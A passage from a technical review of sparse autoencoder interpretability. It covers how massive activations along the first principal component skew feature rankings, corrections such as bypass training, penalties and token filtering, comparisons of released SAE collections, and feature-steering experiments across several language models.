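A more thorough correction, which Delisle and Tan call bypass, removes PC1 before training. The SAE receives the hidden state minus its component along $v$, and the editor adds that component back to the reconstruction. Adding it back is essential because the model depends on PC1. Replacing every token's PC1 component with the overall average raised the loss from 2.6 to 4.6 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.6 to 8.4 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The table shows the share of features that recur in another run.

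| Model | Whole dictionary | Top 50 | Top 50, aligned features excluded | Top 50, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9% | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4% | 4.0% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1% | 87.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

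Bypass also improves the reconstruction, because a standard SAE uses up its features on PC1. At spike tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active features were PC1-aligned. In Qwen, 27 of the 64 were also PC1-aligned at ordinary tokens. Bypass lowered the error outside PC1 by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. The loss caused by inserting the SAE into the model fell by 44% in Qwen and by at most 11% in the others. Bypass carries one extra number per token, but most of the gain remained when Delisle and Tan allowed one fewer active feature to compensate. The main drawback is that the SAE must be retrained. The dictionary also no longer describes PC1, so it cannot be used to study the sink.

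Another option is to change the training objective. The two features in the example above need coefficients that add up to 500, while a single feature along $v$ needs only 100. TopK doesn't penalize the larger total because it limits how many features fire, not how strongly. Delisle and Tan added a penalty $\beta\sum_j z_j$ to the training loss of GPT-2's SAE. With $\beta = 0.3$, the share of the top 50 features that recur rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active features and the error outside PC1 changed by less than 1%. With an older design that uses such a penalty instead of TopK, the share was 95% to 100% in all eight models they tested.

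The penalty makes PC1-aligned features reproducible but leaves them at the top of the ranking. Their number rose from 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. Someone editing hidden states would then find the same features in every run, but many would still partly encode PC1. The penalty's strength also needs care, because the same $\beta$ switched off nearly the whole dictionary in a separate GPT-2 experiment that limited the size of each training step's gradient.

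Starting training with one feature pointing along PC1 was less successful. It reduced the typical number of tiles in GPT-2 from 65 to one and raised the share of recurring top features from 5.5% to 68%, but the error outside PC1 grew from 14.9% to 16.5%. Doubling the dictionary size left the number of tiles about the same.

### Dropping the first position

Leaving out the first position takes even less computation, but it works only where that position has nearly all the massive activations. As the earlier figures showed, it ends PC1's dominance in Llama-3.1-8B but barely changes it in Qwen-2.5-7B. In GPT-2, PC1's share of the variance fell from 97% to 4%, but in Pythia-1.4B it fell only from 96% to 92%. The Llama result also depends on the BOS token. Without that token, PC1 still had 91% of the variance after the first position was left out, which suggests that massive activations then appear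 at later tokens too.

In Gemma-2-2B, excluding the first position lowered the share from 77% to 67%, while excluding all special tokens lowered it to 15%. The likely reason for the difference is that Gemma's tokenizer pads short texts on the left, so the BOS token is often not at position 0. When editing hidden states, it is therefore safer to exclude BOS by token ID than by position.

A related change affects only the ranking and requires no retraining. When Delisle and Tan left the first position's prediction out of the damage measure in GPT-2, 70% of the top 50 features recurred. Much of the apparent importance of GPT-2's tiles therefore came from predicting the second token of each text.

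### Where the problem is small or remains

The ranking problem appeared in the seven models where PC1 accounted for at least 93% of the variance. PC1 accounted for less in Gemma-2-2B (78%) and Gemma-2-9B (70%), where the most important features recurred in 87% and 92% of cases even without bypass. The problem also varies with depth. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounted for only 11% of the variance, and the most important features recurred in 96% of cases without bypass and 92% with it.

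No correction made the dictionaries as a whole much more reproducible. Between 44% and 68% of all features recurred across runs, with or without bypass. Massive activations therefore explain which features an importance ranking selects, but not why so many ordinary features differ between runs. Bypass also made almost no difference when Delisle and Tan used SAE features to classify texts by topic, sentiment or emotion. Accuracy with 20 features, averaged over four tasks, changed by less than one percentage point in every model.

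### Steering with corrected rankings

Delisle and Tan tested whether better rankings yield better features for edits. Their task was to make a model switch between "is" and "are". They took a sentence and a donor sentence whose subject had the other grammatical number, and moved the coefficients of a set $J$ of five features to their values in the donor:

$$h \;\to\; h + \lambda \sum_{j \in J} \big(z_j(h_{\text{donor}}) - z_j(h)\big)\, d_j$$

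The five features were chosen from the top 50 of each ranking by a search on separate examples. An edit counted as a success if it changed the preferred verb and the same edit with a control sentence did not. In the control sentence, only a noun other than the subject changed. The table gives success rates at $\lambda = 1$.

| Model | Standard top 50 | Aligned features excluded | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
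| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

With aligned features excluded, doubling the strength raised success to 49% in GPT-2, 73% in Pythia-1.4B and 47% in Qwen, while success with the standard ranking stayed at or below 0.5%. Almost all of the effect came from one feature. Both rankings used the same SAE, so the useful features were already in its dictionary but were obscured by the standard ranking. Retraining with bypass did not consistently improve success further.

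Success was much rarer on a second task, in which the model must name the person who receives an object. Excluding aligned features raised success on this task from 0.4% to 12.3% in GPT-2, but no method exceeded 3.3% in any other model. Both tasks have two possible answers, and a known part of the sentence determines which is correct. Their results are therefore weak evidence about steering a model's tone, honesty or willingness to refuse, where success depends on long generated answers.

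### What released dictionaries exclude

Developers of public SAEs had taken precautions against extreme tokens before this work. Delisle and Tan applied about 51 released dictionaries to Wikipedia text and compared the error outside PC1 with the total error. A ratio of 1 means PC1 does not distort the score.

| Collection | Treatment of extreme tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | excludes start, end and padding tokens | 1.04–1.56 |
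| Gemma Scope 2 | excludes the same tokens | 1.35–2.20 |
| Llama Scope | excludes the same tokens | 1.02–1.06 |
| OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 | rescales every vector to the same length | 1.03 |
| Qwen Scope, all tokens | none in this measurement | 4–220 |
| Qwen Scope, longest vectors removed | excludes vectors of extreme length | 1.03–1.09 |

Excluding special tokens can work well. In Google's first Gemma Scope, from 2024, which excluded them, the distortion is about 5% in most layers, although it reaches 56% in the middle of Gemma-2-9B. The exclusion is less effective in Gemma Scope 2, which Delisle and Tan tested on Gemma-3-1B. By the formula above, a ratio of 2.2 means that PC1 still has at least 54% of the variance after the exclusion. This fits the finding that larger Gemma-3 models have massive activations at ordinary words as well as special tokens.

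A filter on vector length handles this case better because it doesn't depend on the token's identity. Qwen Scope used one but did not publish the cutoff. Delisle and Tan found that in the early and middle layers, cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length each removed about 0.8% of the tokens. The exact choice hardly matters there because spike tokens have much longer vectors than ordinary tokens. In a late layer, however, a cutoff of 20 times the median removed nothing.

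An SAE trained without spike tokens reconstructs them very poorly. On unfiltered text at layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, the error of the Qwen Scope SAEs outside PC1 was about 180 to 240 times the variance outside PC1. When Delisle and Tan trained their own GPT-2 SAE without long vectors and inserted it at every token, the model's loss was 5.3, compared with 4.1 for the standard SAE. Edits made through such an SAE should therefore leave the original hidden states in place at spike tokens. Filtering spike tokens out of training is also not always best for ordinary tokens. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it left 34% of the ordinary tokens' variance outside PC1 unexplained, compared with 28% for the standard SAE and 24% for bypass.

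When inputs are rescaled, the reported error depends on whether it is measured before or after converting back to the original scale. For the same OpenAI dictionary, the ratio is 1.03 on the rescaled vectors and 10.9 on the original scale. Hidden states also differ in scale between layers. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained one SAE on the hidden states of all layers and divided its squared error by the variance so that the layers with the largest values would not dominate training.

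### Scoring features by direction

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, change the encoder instead of the data. A standard encoder scores a feature by a dot product, which grows with the length of the token's vector, even though the next block will discard that length. Their score lets training decide how much length should count:

$$s_i = e^{\beta_i}\,\lVert h-b\rVert^{a_i}\cos(h-b,\, w_i) + c_i$$

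Here $w_i$ is the encoder's direction for feature $i$, and $\beta_i$ and $a_i$ are learned numbers. With $a_i = 1$ the score is an ordinary dot product, up to a constant factor, and with $a_i = 0$ it depends only on direction. In the LLaMA2-7B example, the first token's vector is about 95 times as long as an ordinary one. A dot product would score it 95 times as high as an ordinary vector at the same angle to $w_i$, but with $a_i = 0.26$ its score would be only 3.3 times as high.

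In Qwen3-8B at layer 18, a single exponent shared by all features settled at 0.26. When each feature had its own exponent, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5. Both versions explained about 77% of the variance, the same as a standard SAE. Naihin and Stambler also looked for the one feature that best identified each label in eight sets of labelled texts. The average accuracy of these features was 66.7% with the standard SAE and 81.3% with the new one. Most of the standard SAE's features had no counterpart in the new SAE, and 86% of the unmatched features' firings were on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors.

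For editing, the benefit was clearest in ablation. Naihin and Stambler removed the features that best identified a concept and measured the ratio of the intended effect to side effects on other outputs. As they removed more features, the ratio rose from 8.4 to 21.8 with the new encoder and fell from 5.6 to 1.4 with the standard one. Steering with single features changed the model's output about equally with either encoder, so the new encoder gave editors a better selection of features, but not stronger ones.

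It is unclear how much of this is due to massive activations. Spike tokens were only about 0.8% of tokens in Delisle and Tan's measurements at the same layer, so most of the longest quarter of vectors come from other tokens. Naihin and Stambler also state that the standard SAE rebuilds the longest quarter of vectors at 9.5 times their true length. This is hard to reconcile with the SAE explaining 77% of the variance, because if 9.5 were typical of those tokens, the overall squared error would be at least 18 times the variance. The figure may come from a few extreme tokens or from a different sample.

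The advantage was smaller in Gemma-2-2B, at 3.4 percentage points, and it disappeared in the deep layers of models that use LayerNorm. Standard scoring was better at detecting sentiment in Qwen3-8B. Scoring by direction does not correct the variance figure, because training still minimizes the squared error of the original hidden states. If spike tokens remain in the data, PC1 still dominates that error, so the score outside PC1 has to be measured separately.
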